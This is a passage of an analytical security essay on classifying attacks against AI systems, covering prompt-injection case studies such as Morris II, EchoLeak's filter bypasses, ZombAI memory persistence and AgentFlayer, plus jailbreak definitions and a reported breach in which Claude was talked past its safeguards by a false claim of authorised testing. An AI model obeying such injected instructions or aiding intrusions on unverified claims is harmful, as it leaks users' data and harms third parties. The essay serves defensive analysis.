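2. The victim later asks the assistant to draft a message. The assistant searches the mailbox for related emails and finds the attacker's.
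3. The instructions use role-play to get the model to cooperate. The model copies them into the draft, together with private information from other emails.
4. The victim sends the draft. The instructions are now in the recipient's mailbox, and the process can start again.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* codes the worm as having five stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence, lateral movement and actions on objective. A shorter essay with the same title, by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), confirms that the worm showed no reconnaissance or command and control.

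The attacker, however, acts only once, by sending the first email. The victims and their assistants do everything else. Some of the stages also can't be separated in practice. The model reads the instructions and follows them while writing a single draft, so a defender can't intervene between initial access and privilege escalation. Likewise, the worm spreads and the private information leaves in the same outgoing email, so stopping that email prevents both.

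The defender still has several opportunities, but they do not line up with the five stages:

- The mail system can scan the email before storing it.
- The assistant can leave strangers' emails out of its search.
- Software can compare the draft with the emails the assistant found and block it if it copies their instructions.
- The victim can read the draft before sending it.
- A filter on outgoing mail can look for private information.

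A scan for malicious instructions may miss a new wording, and a busy person may not read the draft. Leaving strangers' emails out of the search is a more reliable defence against the first infection because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. However, the worm could still arrive later in a colleague's email, and the assistant would miss every useful email from a new customer.

### Whether a waiting email is persistence

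Nassi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of persistence. In the *retrieval-dependent* kind, the instructions sit in a mailbox or document store and reach the model only if a search finds them. In the *retrieval-independent* kind, they sit in the assistant's own memory, which the model reads in every conversation.

The second kind is persistence in the ordinary sense. In one attack, a shared document caused ChatGPT to save the attacker's text as a memory. That text then influenced every later conversation, even if the user never opened the document again.

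The first kind is more doubtful. The Morris II email waits in the mailbox until a search finds it. The authors define initial access as when the instructions enter the text the model reads, so by their own definitions this wait comes before initial access, and the attacker has no foothold yet. If a phishing email sat unopened in an inbox for a month, a security analyst would say that the attacker had delivered it and was waiting for someone to open it.

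The email stays in the mailbox after the assistant has found it and followed its instructions, so a later search may find it again. That would give the attacker a second chance without any more work, which is a good part of what security teams mean by persistence. Schneier and colleagues describe this in a worm that infects an email archive and runs again each time the assistant summarises old messages. The persistence is weak, though, because searches tend to favour recent emails on the same subject, and newer ones gradually push the attacker's email down the results.

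A waiting email should therefore count as persistence only if its instructions have already worked once and can work again. A report would need to show that the instructions remained available after the first success, and preferably that they worked a second time.

If retrieval-dependent persistence does not count as a stage, 17 of the 22 longer cases still have four or more stages. The share of the 36 cases with at least four stages would fall from 61% to 47%, so long attacks would still be common but no longer the majority.

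### EchoLeak, an email that nobody opens

Aim Security, a firm that studies AI products, reported EchoLeak in June 2025. The attack began with an email to an employee whose company used Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a question on a related subject, Copilot's search returned the email along with the company's own documents. Instructions in the email made Copilot put confidential information into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser sent the information out when it tried to load the image.

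Under the paper's definitions, this attack has four stages: initial access, privilege escalation, persistence in the mailbox, and data theft. A stricter count includes only initial access and data theft, because the email's wait in the mailbox was part of its delivery, and the paper's label for the privilege escalation, "auto RAG mix", describes how the email reached the model. As with Morris II, the attacker only had to send one email.

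Yet Microsoft had defences against the attack at three points. One filter looked for malicious instructions in incoming text, another removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and the web page limited which sites a browser could load images from. The researchers got past the first by wording the email as if it were meant for a person, the second by writing the link in a form that the filter missed, and the third by routing the image request through a Microsoft service that the page allowed.

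The link filter and the restriction on images were ordinary code, and each had a separate hole that the researchers had to find. This made the attack harder to prepare and gave Microsoft specific holes to close afterwards. The number of stages doesn't include the work of finding those holes, because the paper's chain starts when the text reaches the model.

### Stages, actions and opportunities

A "long" attack can be one with many stages, one in which the attacker acts many times, or one that the defender has many chances to stop. The table counts stages as the authors define them and leaves out the attacker's preparation.

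| Attack | Stages | Attacker's separate actions | Main opportunities to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A jailbreak typed into a chatbot | 3 | 1 | Check the message; check the reply |
| EchoLeak | 4 | 1 | Filter the email; keep it apart from confidential files; remove links; restrict images |
| Morris II | 5 | 1 | Scan the email; limit the search; check the draft; have the user read it; filter outgoing mail |
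| ChatGPT ZombAI | 5 | 2 or more | Filter the web page; ask the user before saving a memory; block the fetching of commands; watch for outgoing data |

Rehberger published an attack called ChatGPT ZombAI in October 2024. A web page got ChatGPT to save an instruction in its memory. ChatGPT then visited a GitHub page at the start of each new conversation and followed whatever instructions the attacker had posted there.

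The paper lists five stages for both ZombAI and Morris II, but the two attacks are very different for a defender. After releasing Morris II, its author can only wait. The attacker behind ZombAI can see what comes back and decide what to do next, much like an intruder inside a company's network. A defender can therefore look for the repeated traffic and block a single address.

Only one other attack in the list, Reprompt, which targeted Microsoft Copilot, had command and control that worked through prompts as ZombAI's did. In several others, the injected instructions got an agent to run code that installed ordinary malware, which received commands through conventional channels. Those attacks used the model only to get in, and the rest was the kind of intrusion that ATT&CK was built to describe. Its columns for persistence and command and control apply to them without modification.

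Defenders don't necessarily have a way to stop an attack at every stage. Nassi and colleagues reviewed 21 kinds of defence and found none against reconnaissance and only three each against command and control and lateral movement. Most of the research has gone into the first two stages, where a defence usually has to recognise malicious text.

Most of the 21 defenses only make an attack less likely or limit the damage. The few that can prevent anything, such as running an agent's actions in an isolated environment, all restrict what the product can do. This leaves defenders with few options at some stages of an attack.

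### The order of the stages

Reconnaissance is the first stage of Lockheed Martin's kill chain but the third stage of the promptware chain. In the promptware chain, the injected instructions direct the model to find out what it can access, using its ability to reason about its situation. An attacker can therefore target a company's assistant while knowing little about it beforehand.

This is a real difference in who does the work, but the order changes partly because of naming. ATT&CK and ATLAS have two columns for finding things out. Reconnaissance covers research on the target in preparation for an attack, while Discovery covers what an intruder learns from inside the system. The paper's third stage is closer to Discovery, which has always come after access.

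An analyst who used only the promptware chain would have no stage in which to record the earlier kind of research, although attackers still do it. EchoLeak's creators had to learn how Copilot's filters worked, and whoever sent the calendar invitation had to know that the assistant read event titles and could open Zoom.

The order also varies in attacks on other kinds of AI. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) worked out the sequence of tactics in the 15 case studies that ATLAS then contained. In one of them, an attacker poisoned the data behind a malware detector on VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. The attacker obtained tools, prepared misleading files, and then gained access by submitting them, so in ATLAS terms AI Attack Staging came before Initial Access.

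Conventional intrusions also vary in the techniques they use and the order they use them in. *The Procedural Semantics Gap in Structured CTI* (2025) compared pairs of hacking campaigns recorded in ATT&CK and looked for the longest series of techniques that both used in the same order. Most pairs shared only short series, and even campaigns by the same group often differed widely. ATT&CK doesn't record when each technique happened, so the techniques had to be sorted by tactic first, and the comparison can't show the true order of events. Still, the result suggests that the variety among attacks on AI is no reason to think a matrix suits them less than it suits conventional intrusions.

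### Phases in the ATLAS case studies

Tidjon and Khomh also looked at attacks from two other sources, research papers and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. Their table gives the position of each tactic in each attack, so it is possible to count the steps:

| Source | Attacks | Fewest steps | Most steps | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS case studies | 15 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
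| AI Incident Database | 8 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Research papers | 14 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The longest ATLAS case was a nine-step attack that planted hidden behaviour in models inside mobile apps. The shortest involved a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a face-recognition company.

The ATLAS cases have more stages than the attacks in papers, mainly because they concern whole systems. In a paper on altered images, the researcher can usually send images to the model from the start. A team attacking a company's product has to find the model and get access to it first.

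Eight of the 14 papers have the same three steps: prepare an altered input, evade the model, and cause an impact. The last two are a single event, recorded under two tactics as Evade AI Model (then called Evade ML Model). If they count as one step, 13 of the 14 papers describe attacks with no more than two steps, so the single-step objection fits this research well, apart from the preparation.

The figures for incidents are even less reliable because some of the eight were not attacks on a model. In one, fraudsters used AI to clone a company director's voice, deceive people and steal $35 million.

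The number of steps can also change when someone looks at the same attack again. In one ATLAS case, Microsoft's own security staff attacked the company's Azure machine learning service. Tidjon and Khomh divided this attack into six phases. Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems*, a later study that includes both of the earlier authors, divided it into eight:

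| Phase | 2022 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Collect public information about the models | Yes | Yes |
| Enter the internal network with valid accounts | Yes | Yes |
| Find the model and its training data | Yes | Yes |
| Copy them out of the network | | Yes |
| Prepare altered inputs | Yes | Yes |
| Reach the live service through an exposed interface | Yes | Yes |
| Test the altered inputs on the live service | | Yes |
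| Carry out the attack | Yes | Yes |

ATLAS may have revised its record of the attack between the two studies. Either way, the higher count does mean more opportunities for the defender in this case, because a defender could detect both added phases. Copying a model out of a network moves a lot of data, which a monitoring system could notice, and a test on the live service would leave traces in its logs.

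That is less clear for the prompt injection cases in the later study. Foundjem and colleagues added four early ones to the list of incidents, including one from 2022 in which Twitter users took over a bot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. They gave each case four or five stages, among them reconnaissance, access to the model and preparation of the attack. The Twitter users simply replied to the bot with new instructions. Under the promptware definitions, an attack like that would have at most three stages, because the promptware chain starts when the message arrives.

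The totals in these studies therefore can't be compared directly. ATLAS counts preparation, while the promptware chain counts what the instructions do after delivery. The same attack could have five stages under one framework and two under the other.

### Models alone and models with tools

The objection that attacks have only a single step is mostly right for a language model with no tools, no memory and no access to other people's data. An attacker's instructions can't persist or spread in such a system. The three remaining promptware stages all describe the same exchange, and the defender can check only the message and the reply.

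Preparation is the main exception. In another ATLAS case, a team took eight steps to fool a face-identification system with a physical object. The last step may have taken only a moment in front of a camera, but the earlier ones included getting into the system that held the model.

The objection is much weaker for agents. In AgentFlayer, a 2025 demonstration against the coding tool Cursor, the attacker sent a company a support request containing hidden instructions. The company's software copied the request into Jira, where its developers tracked their tasks. When a developer asked Cursor to summarise the open tasks, Cursor read the instructions, searched the developer's files for credentials and sent them to the attacker. These steps happened at different times and in different systems, all controlled by the company. The company could have restricted what Cursor could read and contact,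 as in Pillar Security's similar example, and could also have kept outside requests away from the tool.

The attacker still acted only once, as in EchoLeak and Morris II. A security team that expects an attacker to act repeatedly, as network intruders do, may therefore wait for a second hostile act that never comes. Most of the events worth watching are actions the agent takes with its legitimate permissions, such as opening a file or sending a request.

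The company's settings also determine how many chances it has to stop an attack. The attack on Cursor ran uninterrupted because the developer had switched on a mode in which the tool acts without asking. With that mode off, Cursor would have asked for approval before taking these actions, and the developer could have refused.

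## The objection that jailbreaks mix security with misuse

When a company investigates a security incident, it normally asks who the attacker was, who the victim was, and which permission the attacker exceeded. These questions were easy to answer in the theft of the accounts clerk's password. A stranger attacked the company and copied files that only its staff had permission to open.

Critics of the matrix argue that a jailbreak can be misuse without being an intrusion. Suppose a student with an ordinary account gets a chatbot to explain how to pick a neighbour's lock, which the provider forbids. The student has broken the provider's terms of use but hasn't entered anyone else's account or read anyone else's files.

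MITRE set up a scheme for companies to exchange anonymised reports of AI incidents. Its *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) includes the attacker and the affected system and users among the facts worth sharing. In a report on the student's jailbreak, the attacker and the only affected user would be the same person.

### Four cases

| Case | Attacker | Victim | Permission exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
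| A user gets forbidden information from a chatbot | The user | Nobody yet | None, though the user broke the provider's terms |
| A stranger's document makes a user's assistant leak files | The document's author | The user | The author had no right to the files |
| A player talks the agent Freysa into paying out $47,000 | The player | Nobody, because the game invited attempts | The agent's instructions forbade the payment, but the game's rules allowed it |
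| A jailbroken model helps someone break into a company | The model's user | The company, which may have no dealings with the model's provider | Access to the company's systems |

The leaking assistant is the only one of these that looks like an ordinary breach of the system the model is part of.

Freysa was a public game in which players paid a fee for each message they sent to the agent, and most of each fee went into the prize the agent guarded. The winner persuaded the agent that its function for paying out money was for receiving it.

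Suppose a customer used the same argument on a shop's refund agent. The message, the model's mistake and the transfer could all be identical, but the shop would have lost money it had never invited the customer to take. An analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the conversation alone, and has to find out what the money's owner had agreed to.

This is less of a problem for the matrix than it may seem. When a bank hires a tester to break into its network, the tester uses techniques from ATT&CK, and nobody thinks those techniques should be removed from ATT&CK because the bank consented. An analyst can record the technique and, separately, whether the tester had permission.

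The user of the jailbroken model first violates the provider's terms, then breaks into the company. The break-in is plainly a security incident, but the company may not use AI at all, and the provider that runs the model may have suffered no intrusion into its own systems.

### Willison's distinction

In *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Willison's definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, separate the terms by what the attacker exploits:

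- *Prompt injection* is an attack on an application built on a language model. It works by joining untrusted text to a trusted prompt that the application's developer wrote.
- *Jailbreaking* is an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself.

Willison took the word "injection" from SQL injection, and he counts an attack as an injection only if trusted and untrusted text are joined.

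Distinguishing prompt injection from jailbreaking helps show who can act against an attack. The company that builds an application can limit what the model does with untrusted text, but usually can't retrain the model. Promptfoo's *Prompt Injection vs Jailbreaking*, a guide from a company that sells testing tools, also separates attacks on an application's architecture from attacks on a model's safety training. A manager who confuses the two and thinks prompt injection means getting a chatbot to tell rude jokes may see no danger in an assistant that reads emails from strangers.

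Willison's test is harder to apply than it looks, though, because most public chatbots put a developer's prompt ahead of whatever the user types, so nearly every message joins trusted and untrusted text. The student's question about locks does too, although it was aimed at the model's safety training. Joined text is therefore necessary for an injection but not sufficient, so an analyst also has to ask what the attacker was trying to get past.

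One input can be both an injection and a jailbreak. For example, a web page could contain hidden text that gets a model to play a character with no rules, then tells it to write a threatening letter to the user's employer. The text is an injection because it takes control of a model whose user only wanted a summary of the page. It's also a jailbreak because it gets the model to write something its developer trained it to refuse.

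Many prompt injections need no jailbreak. Nassi and colleagues point out that if an attacker plants instructions only for something the model would do in normal use, getting those instructions into the model's input may be enough. An email assistant forwards files every day, so it may not have been trained to refuse to forward one to a stranger.

Specialists have not settled on Willison's definitions. In Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking*, Sander Schulhoff writes that he used to see jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection but changed his mind after an online discussion that included Willison. But OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, groups jailbreaking with prompt injection in its 2025 list for language models.

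### Jailbreaking as privilege escalation

In an ordinary intrusion, privilege escalation means gaining permissions that the attacker did not start with, for example by turning a clerk's account into an administrator's. Nassi and colleagues argue that jailbreaking does the same thing to a model. They accept that a model has no user accounts or administrator in the usual sense. By gaining privilege, they mean getting the model to use abilities that it was trained, or instructed by the operator, to withhold.

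This definition of jailbreaking is broader than Willison's. Freysa's winner used an injection but no jailbreak by Willison's definitions, because no safety filter forbids payments in general. Nassi and colleagues also count getting past refusals that come from an operator's instructions, so by their definition the winner escalated privileges as well.

The comparison explains why jailbreaks matter in longer attacks. An intruder with a clerk's login has got into the network but can't open the payroll. An attacker whose text has reached the model is in a similar position if the model won't follow the instructions in it, and a jailbreak is a way to overcome that second obstacle.

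However, a model's willingness differs from a permission. MITRE defines Privilege Escalation in ATLAS as gaining higher-level permissions on a system or network, with examples that run from full control of a machine to an account allowed to perform one specific function. An administrator can list who holds such permissions and revoke them, but nobody can list all the requests a model will grant, and a small change in wording may change its answer. An intruder who becomes an administrator can also do most of what administrators do, while a jailbreak may produce a single forbidden answer and then fail on the next question.

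Mistaken refusals also pose a problem. Suppose a novelist asks how a poison works in a famous detective story, the model wrongly refuses, and the novelist rewords the question and gets an answer. If privilege were only the model's willingness to answer, the novelist would have escalated privileges. Nassi and colleagues can avoid this conclusion because they describe a jailbreak as a way past a boundary that blocks unwanted behaviour. But then an analyst has to know what the provider wants its model to refuse, which is a question about acceptable use.

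### When an operator relies on a refusal

An access control checks, usually in ordinary code, whether a particular person may do a particular thing. A refusal is trained behaviour that depends on the text the model has processed and how the user phrased the request, often without reliable information about who the user is.

An operator may still use refusals as if they were access controls. Suppose a bank gives its assistant a function that can read any account, and tells it to discuss only the logged-in customer's account. A customer then talks the assistant into revealing a neighbour's balance. This is a security incident because an attacker has seen a victim's account without permission, even though the model's refusal was the only safeguard.

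The bank should have designed its function to check the customer's identity, so that no argument with the assistant could open the neighbour's account. But the assistant was still an access control, though a weak one, and a customer who talks their way past it has still breached the bank's security.

"Privilege escalation" therefore describes a jailbreak well when the model's refusal protects something that belongs to someone else, such as data, money or control of a tool. The student gained only an answer, so the term is a poor description of that jailbreak.

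The distinction between security and misuse would be less clear if a provider offered vetted biologists a version of its model that answers questions the public version refuses. A member of the public who jailbroke the public version would then get answers the provider had reserved for those biologists. That is closer to exceeding a permission, even though the model never checked anyone's identity.

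The other extreme is removing refusals from one's own copy of a model. MITRE's ATLAS entry *LLM Jailbreak* covers this as well. Someone can download an open model, retrain it until it stops refusing, and share the result on a public site. Calling this privilege escalation would be odd, since a person who can rewrite the model's parameters already has complete control over it.

### Jailbreaks and outside harm in ATLAS

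The ATLAS entry classifies jailbreaks by the attacker's purpose. A jailbreak is Defense Evasion if the attacker wants the model to reveal information or write harmful content, and Privilege Escalation if the attacker wants to use the model's tools or have it act for them. This useful division roughly separates the student from the customer who takes over a refund agent.

A jailbreak can be a breach as well as misuse, because the information a model reveals may belong to someone else. If a bank's assistant already had the balance of a user's neighbour in its context and repeated it to the user, an analyst could follow the jailbreak entry and classify the attack as Defense Evasion. That label alone would not show that the assistant had disclosed someone's private data.

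ATLAS defines Impact as damage to "your AI systems and data", which assumes that the reader owns the system under attack. But the Impact column also includes a technique called External Harms, which covers damage to an organisation's finances or reputation, to its users or to the public. A jailbreak that led to someone being poisoned could therefore be labelled Impact, but the student's lock-picking lesson would not be unless someone acted on it.

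The other place is Resource Development, the column for what attackers acquire before an attack. MITRE's *Generative AI* describes attackers who obtain a model to help them write malware or phishing emails. It notes that they may need to jailbreak the model and may also need to break the developer's terms of service. ATLAS thus already includes some misuse, as preparation for an attack on someone else.

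### The breach of Mexican government systems

A recent intrusion shows how much the label depends on who keeps the record. In February 2026 the start-up Gambit Security reported that someone had used Anthropic's Claude to break into Mexican government systems. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) explains that Gambit's researchers came across long conversations between the attacker and Claude while testing new ways to find hackers online.

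According to SC Media, the attacker got into the federal tax authority, the civil registry, some state governments and Monterrey's water utility, using 20 security flaws that Claude had identified. Gambit reported the theft of nearly 195 million taxpayer records, along with civil registry files, voter lists and government employees' login details. OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) puts the volume at 150 gigabytes.

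The attacker got past Claude's safeguards after telling it that they were pursuing a bug bounty, a reward that organisations pay to people who find and report flaws. SC Media adds that Claude objected when the attacker asked for help deleting logs and their command history, but complied when they claimed to be doing authorised security research. Tech Brew's *Claude's hack at it* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had disrupted the activity and banned the accounts. Researchers believed the attacker had also asked ChatGPT for advice, and OpenAI said it had identified and blocked attempts to break its policies.

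The size of the theft is less certain. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a reason to want attention, and Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Anthropic's statement supports the part of the story about Claude. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes an analysis of more than 350 artefacts from the intrusion that affected the water utility. Gambit brought the case to Dragos, but this is still a second expert examination of part of the evidence.

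The attacker's cover story makes it hard to identify misuse from a request alone. Honest testers also ask for help finding flaws and writing scripts, but they have the owner's permission. The same answer from Claude could help a tester do legitimate work or help the attacker commit a crime. Claude had no way to check the permission, so its decision depended partly on a claim that anyone could make.

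### Three records of one breach

| Record | How it classifies the case | What it does with the bypass of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK version 20 | A campaign, meaning a connected set of intrusions | The release notes call the breach "AI-assisted" and do not mention a bypass |
| AI Incident Database | An incident involving Claude | The title describes Claude as "reportedly jailbroken" |
| OECD | An AI incident, because the use of AI contributed directly to the harm | The stated reason for the classification is the harm |

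MITRE added the campaign in October 2026. The title in the AI Incident Database's *Report 7042* (2026) mentions the jailbreak before the theft, while MITRE's notes start with the breach and describe AI as assistance.

MITRE's fuller ATT&CK entry on an earlier intrusion, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, takes the same approach. In September 2025 a group that was probably Chinese used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations. The entry's opening description explains that the operators broke the work into small tasks, wrote prompts carefully and adopted personas to get past the model's guardrails. The entry then lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques, such as scanning for flaws, stealing credentials and copying databases, but none of them is for getting past the guardrails.

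The closest entry is Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, which records that the attackers had access to Claude Code and comes right after an entry for the free hacking tools they collected. Glexia's *T1588.007*, a copy of the technique's text, describes AI as something attackers obtain to help with tasks such as research, simple scripts and phishing. MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* covers attackers who ask an AI service about a target's staff, technology or business partners. ATT&CK places this activity before the attacker reaches the victim's systems. In both entries, AI is part of the attacker's equipment.

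This is a sensible way to write a record for the victims. Mexico's tax authority could not see or interrupt the attacker's conversations with Claude, but it could fix the flaws that Claude found. If the attacker had instead hired a human expert and lied about having permission, the tax authority's analysts would have recorded what the expert did to their network. They might have mentioned the lie, but they would not have needed a code for it.

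Anthropic's staff, by contrast, could see the conversations and ban the accounts, and what they most need to recognise next time is the false claim of authorisation. If they searched ATT&CK's technique codes for other attackers who had got past a model's safeguards, they would miss the September campaign. ATLAS has a code for getting past safeguards, so a complete record of either intrusion needs both matrices.

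Even ATLAS may have given these intrusions too little weight. In May 2026, PromptRiskDB listed the maturity of LLM Jailbreak as "demonstrated", although both campaigns seem to qualify it as "realized", the label for real attacks. MITRE may not have updated the entry. Or it may count only incidents in which the AI system was the target, in which case it would be separating attacks on AI from misuse of AI without saying so in the definition.

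Anthropic's investigators already describe misuse in the terms used for intrusions. Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) maps a year of attacks that used AI onto ATT&CK. The results challenged the usual assumption that attackers are more dangerous if they are more technically sophisticated or use more techniques. This finding is plausible if a model can supply skills that its user lacks. Verizon included some of the findings in its 2026 report on data breaches, which ordinary security teams read.

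### Bug bounties and CVE numbers

AI developers have had to decide what counts as a security flaw when they write the rules for their own bug bounties. Those rules have generally kept jailbreaks apart from other flaws:

| Programme | Jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's general bug bounty (2023) | Excluded | OpenAI reasoned that problems with model safety are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly |
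| Google's AI bug bounty (2025) | Excluded | Google asked users to report them through its products' feedback tools |
| Anthropic's model safety bounty (2024 and 2025) | Accepted | Invited researchers could earn up to $15,000, later $25,000, for "universal" jailbreaks on especially dangerous subjects |
| OpenAI's biology bounty for GPT-5 (2025) | Accepted | Vetted applicants competed for $25,000 by looking for one jailbreak that would work on all ten test questions |

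A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden questions. None of these programmes would have paid for a prompt that produced only a single rude poem.

Google's programme drew the line by whether an attack had a victim. It paid for attacks that changed another person's account or extracted their data, which could include indirect prompt injections. The programmes that did pay for jailbreaks chose them by how severe the possible harm was. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought some jailbreaks were worth as much as serious software flaws, but they paid for them under separate rules and selected the researchers who could take part. These terms date from 2023 to 2025, and developers change them often.

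CVE numbers suit jailbreaks badly, for the same reasons they suit most model weaknesses badly. A jailbreak typed into a chatbot also has no victim comparable to the companies whose data EchoLeak exposed. But if many banks used the bank's assistant, a jailbreak that opened other customers' accounts would be a good candidate for a CVE number. The product's maker could add the missing identity check, and every bank would want to know when the fix was made.

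### Keeping misuse out

A good practical reason to keep misuse out of security vocabulary is that a count of security incidents is useful only if the incidents have something in common. If every successful jailbreak counted, a provider with millions of users would record thousands of cases where someone got a chatbot to swear alongside a few thefts of customer data, and the total would mostly reflect how often people test chatbots for fun.

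Words such as "breach" also lead customers to expect that the company will tell them what they have lost and fix the flaw. The student's jailbreak took nothing from any customer. The provider might respond by warning the student, retraining the model or deciding that the rule against explaining locks was too strict, and only the provider can make that last decision.

Providers also differ on what a model should refuse. One company's model may refuse to write an erotic story that another's writes on request. A prompt that gets the story is then a jailbreak of the first model and ordinary use of the second. Network permissions also vary between companies, but people agree much more widely that strangers should not read a company's files than they do about what a chatbot may write.

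This is a strong argument against calling every jailbreak a security incident, but a weaker one against listing jailbreaks in ATLAS. The customer who drains money through a refund agent may use the same method as the student, and an analyst who had to leave the method out of one record would find it harder to connect the two cases.

### Cisco's combined framework

One argument for including misuse is that when a user begins to talk a model past its refusals, the provider's staff often can't tell whether the user wants a rude joke, a script for an intrusion or another customer's data. The methods are the same, and so are some of the countermeasures. PromptRiskDB lists guardrails among the measures for LLM Jailbreak, and a filter that blocks a role-play prompt does so whatever the user's goal. The same staff may also read the logs for both misuse and security attacks.

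In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) build a taxonomy on this overlap. They define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity, and AI safety as helping to ensure that systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly and in line with human values. They combine the two because attackers do, for example by using prompt injection to get past content filters while also stealing a company's training data.

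Under these definitions, the student's jailbreak is a safety problem because it produced content that the provider considers harmful. A provider could also call it unauthorised use, since its terms forbid it, which would make it a security problem too. Cisco's entry for direct prompt injection does not settle whether it is also a security problem, because the entry covers both overriding a system's instructions and getting past its safety constraints, which Willison would separate.

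The framework's structure separates attacks from harmful content more clearly than its definitions do. One part covers technical threats and has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 sub-techniques. The other lists 25 categories of harmful content that users might enter or a model might produce. An analyst can therefore record how someone attacked a model separately from what the model wrote.

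ATLAS lacks that second list. Chang and colleagues rate its coverage of content safety as "No", which is a little harsh, since the jailbreak entry mentions harmful content. (They rate their own framework "Yes" on all seven of their criteria, and Cisco sells AI security products.) But the gap is real. A jailbreak that produces swearing has the same ATLAS code as one that produces instructions for a weapon, although a provider would respond to them very differently.

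Separate labels for method and content would partly meet the demand for precision. The student's jailbreak and the theft from the refund agent could share a method label, and only the jailbreak would need a content label. But neither label identifies a victim or a permission, so a company counting breaches would still have to record those separately. It could then leave the student out of the count and still compare the student's prompt with the thief's.

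## Describing attacks by objective and success rate instead

Labels for an attack's method and for the text it produced leave out what harm the attack did and how reliably someone could repeat it, both of which the attacked company will want to know. Some researchers would base the whole description on these facts and treat the method as a detail.

### Penetration without a break-in

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a system. The tester usually proves success by obtaining something an outsider should not have, such as an administrator's login. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf argue in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) that an attack on AI can succeed without leaving any such proof.

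The main example is an assistant that helps a company's security analysts sort through alerts. An intruder puts instructions on a web page that the assistant later reads, and the assistant then recommends closing the alert about the intruder. The company may miss a serious intrusion even though nobody has broken into the assistant or stolen its data.

The paper therefore defines penetration of an AI system as the feasible induction of AI-governed behaviour that violates an operational objective under an explicit threat model. Each term has a specific meaning:

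- *AI-governed behaviour* is anything the system does that a learned model materially shapes, such as a summary, a ranking or a tool call.
- An *operational objective* is an outcome that the system should preserve even under attack. The assistant's objective is that nobody downgrades, closes or fails to escalate a serious alert without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
- A *threat model* sets out what the attacker can do. This intruder can publish web pages and leave text in logs, but has no login and can't see the assistant's instructions.
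- *Feasible* means that the attacker in the threat model could really carry out the attack. Changing the model's parameters would not be feasible for this intruder.

An assistant that misjudges an alert with no help from an attacker has made an error, but nobody has penetrated it. The paper distinguishes five results that a test can have:

- *Confirmed penetration*: the attacker can make the system violate an objective.
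- *Conditional penetration*: the attacker can do so only under certain settings or permissions.
- *Behavioural susceptibility*: the attacker can influence the system, but no objective has failed.
- *Non-security model failure*: the system goes wrong without a feasible attack.
- *No observed penetration*: none of the tested attacks worked, though others might.

Behavioural susceptibility is a useful category, and ATLAS has no equivalent. If planted text makes the assistant's summary ruder but the alert still reaches an analyst, the technique is the same as in the missed intrusion.

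Allahbakhsh and colleagues present conventional penetration as a special case of their definition, but it doesn't quite fit. A thief who copies a customer database from the assistant's server has not changed the model's behavior, so the theft doesn't meet the definition as worded, though any competent tester would report it. Their definition therefore works better as an addition to the old one than as a replacement.

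It doesn't settle the dispute over misuse either. If one of a provider's objectives is that its chatbot never explains how to pick a lock, the student's jailbreak is a penetration. Otherwise, it is at most a susceptibility. But the provider has to choose its objectives before the test, which is better than arguing about each jailbreak afterwards.

### What a finding must record

The paper lists nine things that a report of a successful test should contain:

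- the threat model
- the operational objective
- the *influence surface*, meaning the input, document, tool or other channel that the attacker used
- the attacker's actions, in order
- the behaviour that these actions induced
- how that behaviour made the objective fail
- evidence that the result is reproducible, such as the number of trials, the success rate, the model version and the prompts
- the effect on the organisation
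- recommended fixes

An ATLAS case study already covers the attacker's actions, and ATLAS links techniques to countermeasures. The main additions are the attacker's objective and evidence that the attack can be reproduced, which together help a company judge how serious a finding is. If the system can act on its own, even a rare failure may be intolerable. Frequent failures may matter little if a later check reliably catches them.

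### The NIST taxonomy

NIST also classifies attacks partly by what the attacker wants, but in much broader terms. On 9 November 2026 it published a new draft of its taxonomy, SP 2400-102 E2026, by Hamin and four co-authors, with comments due by 18 December. The draft sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The March 2025 edition, by Hamin and five co-authors, uses the same dimensions:

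| Dimension | Main categories in the 2025 edition |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive AI, such as a classifier, or generative AI, such as a language model |
| Stage | Training or deployment |
| Goal | Disrupt the system's availability, violate its integrity, compromise privacy or, for generative AI, enable misuse |
| Capability (generative AI) | Control of training data, of the model, or of outside resources that the model reads; or the ability to send queries |
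| Knowledge | Full (white-box), little or none (black-box), or something in between (gray-box) |

An integrity violation makes the system perform badly at its intended task in a way that serves the attacker. Indirect prompt injection depends on the attacker controlling outside resources.

Because NIST's taxonomy treats misuse as a separate goal, an analyst can record that the student got past a restriction set by the system's owner without deciding whether this was a security breach. ATLAS has no such category, so its Impact column stayed blank for the successful one-message jailbreak.

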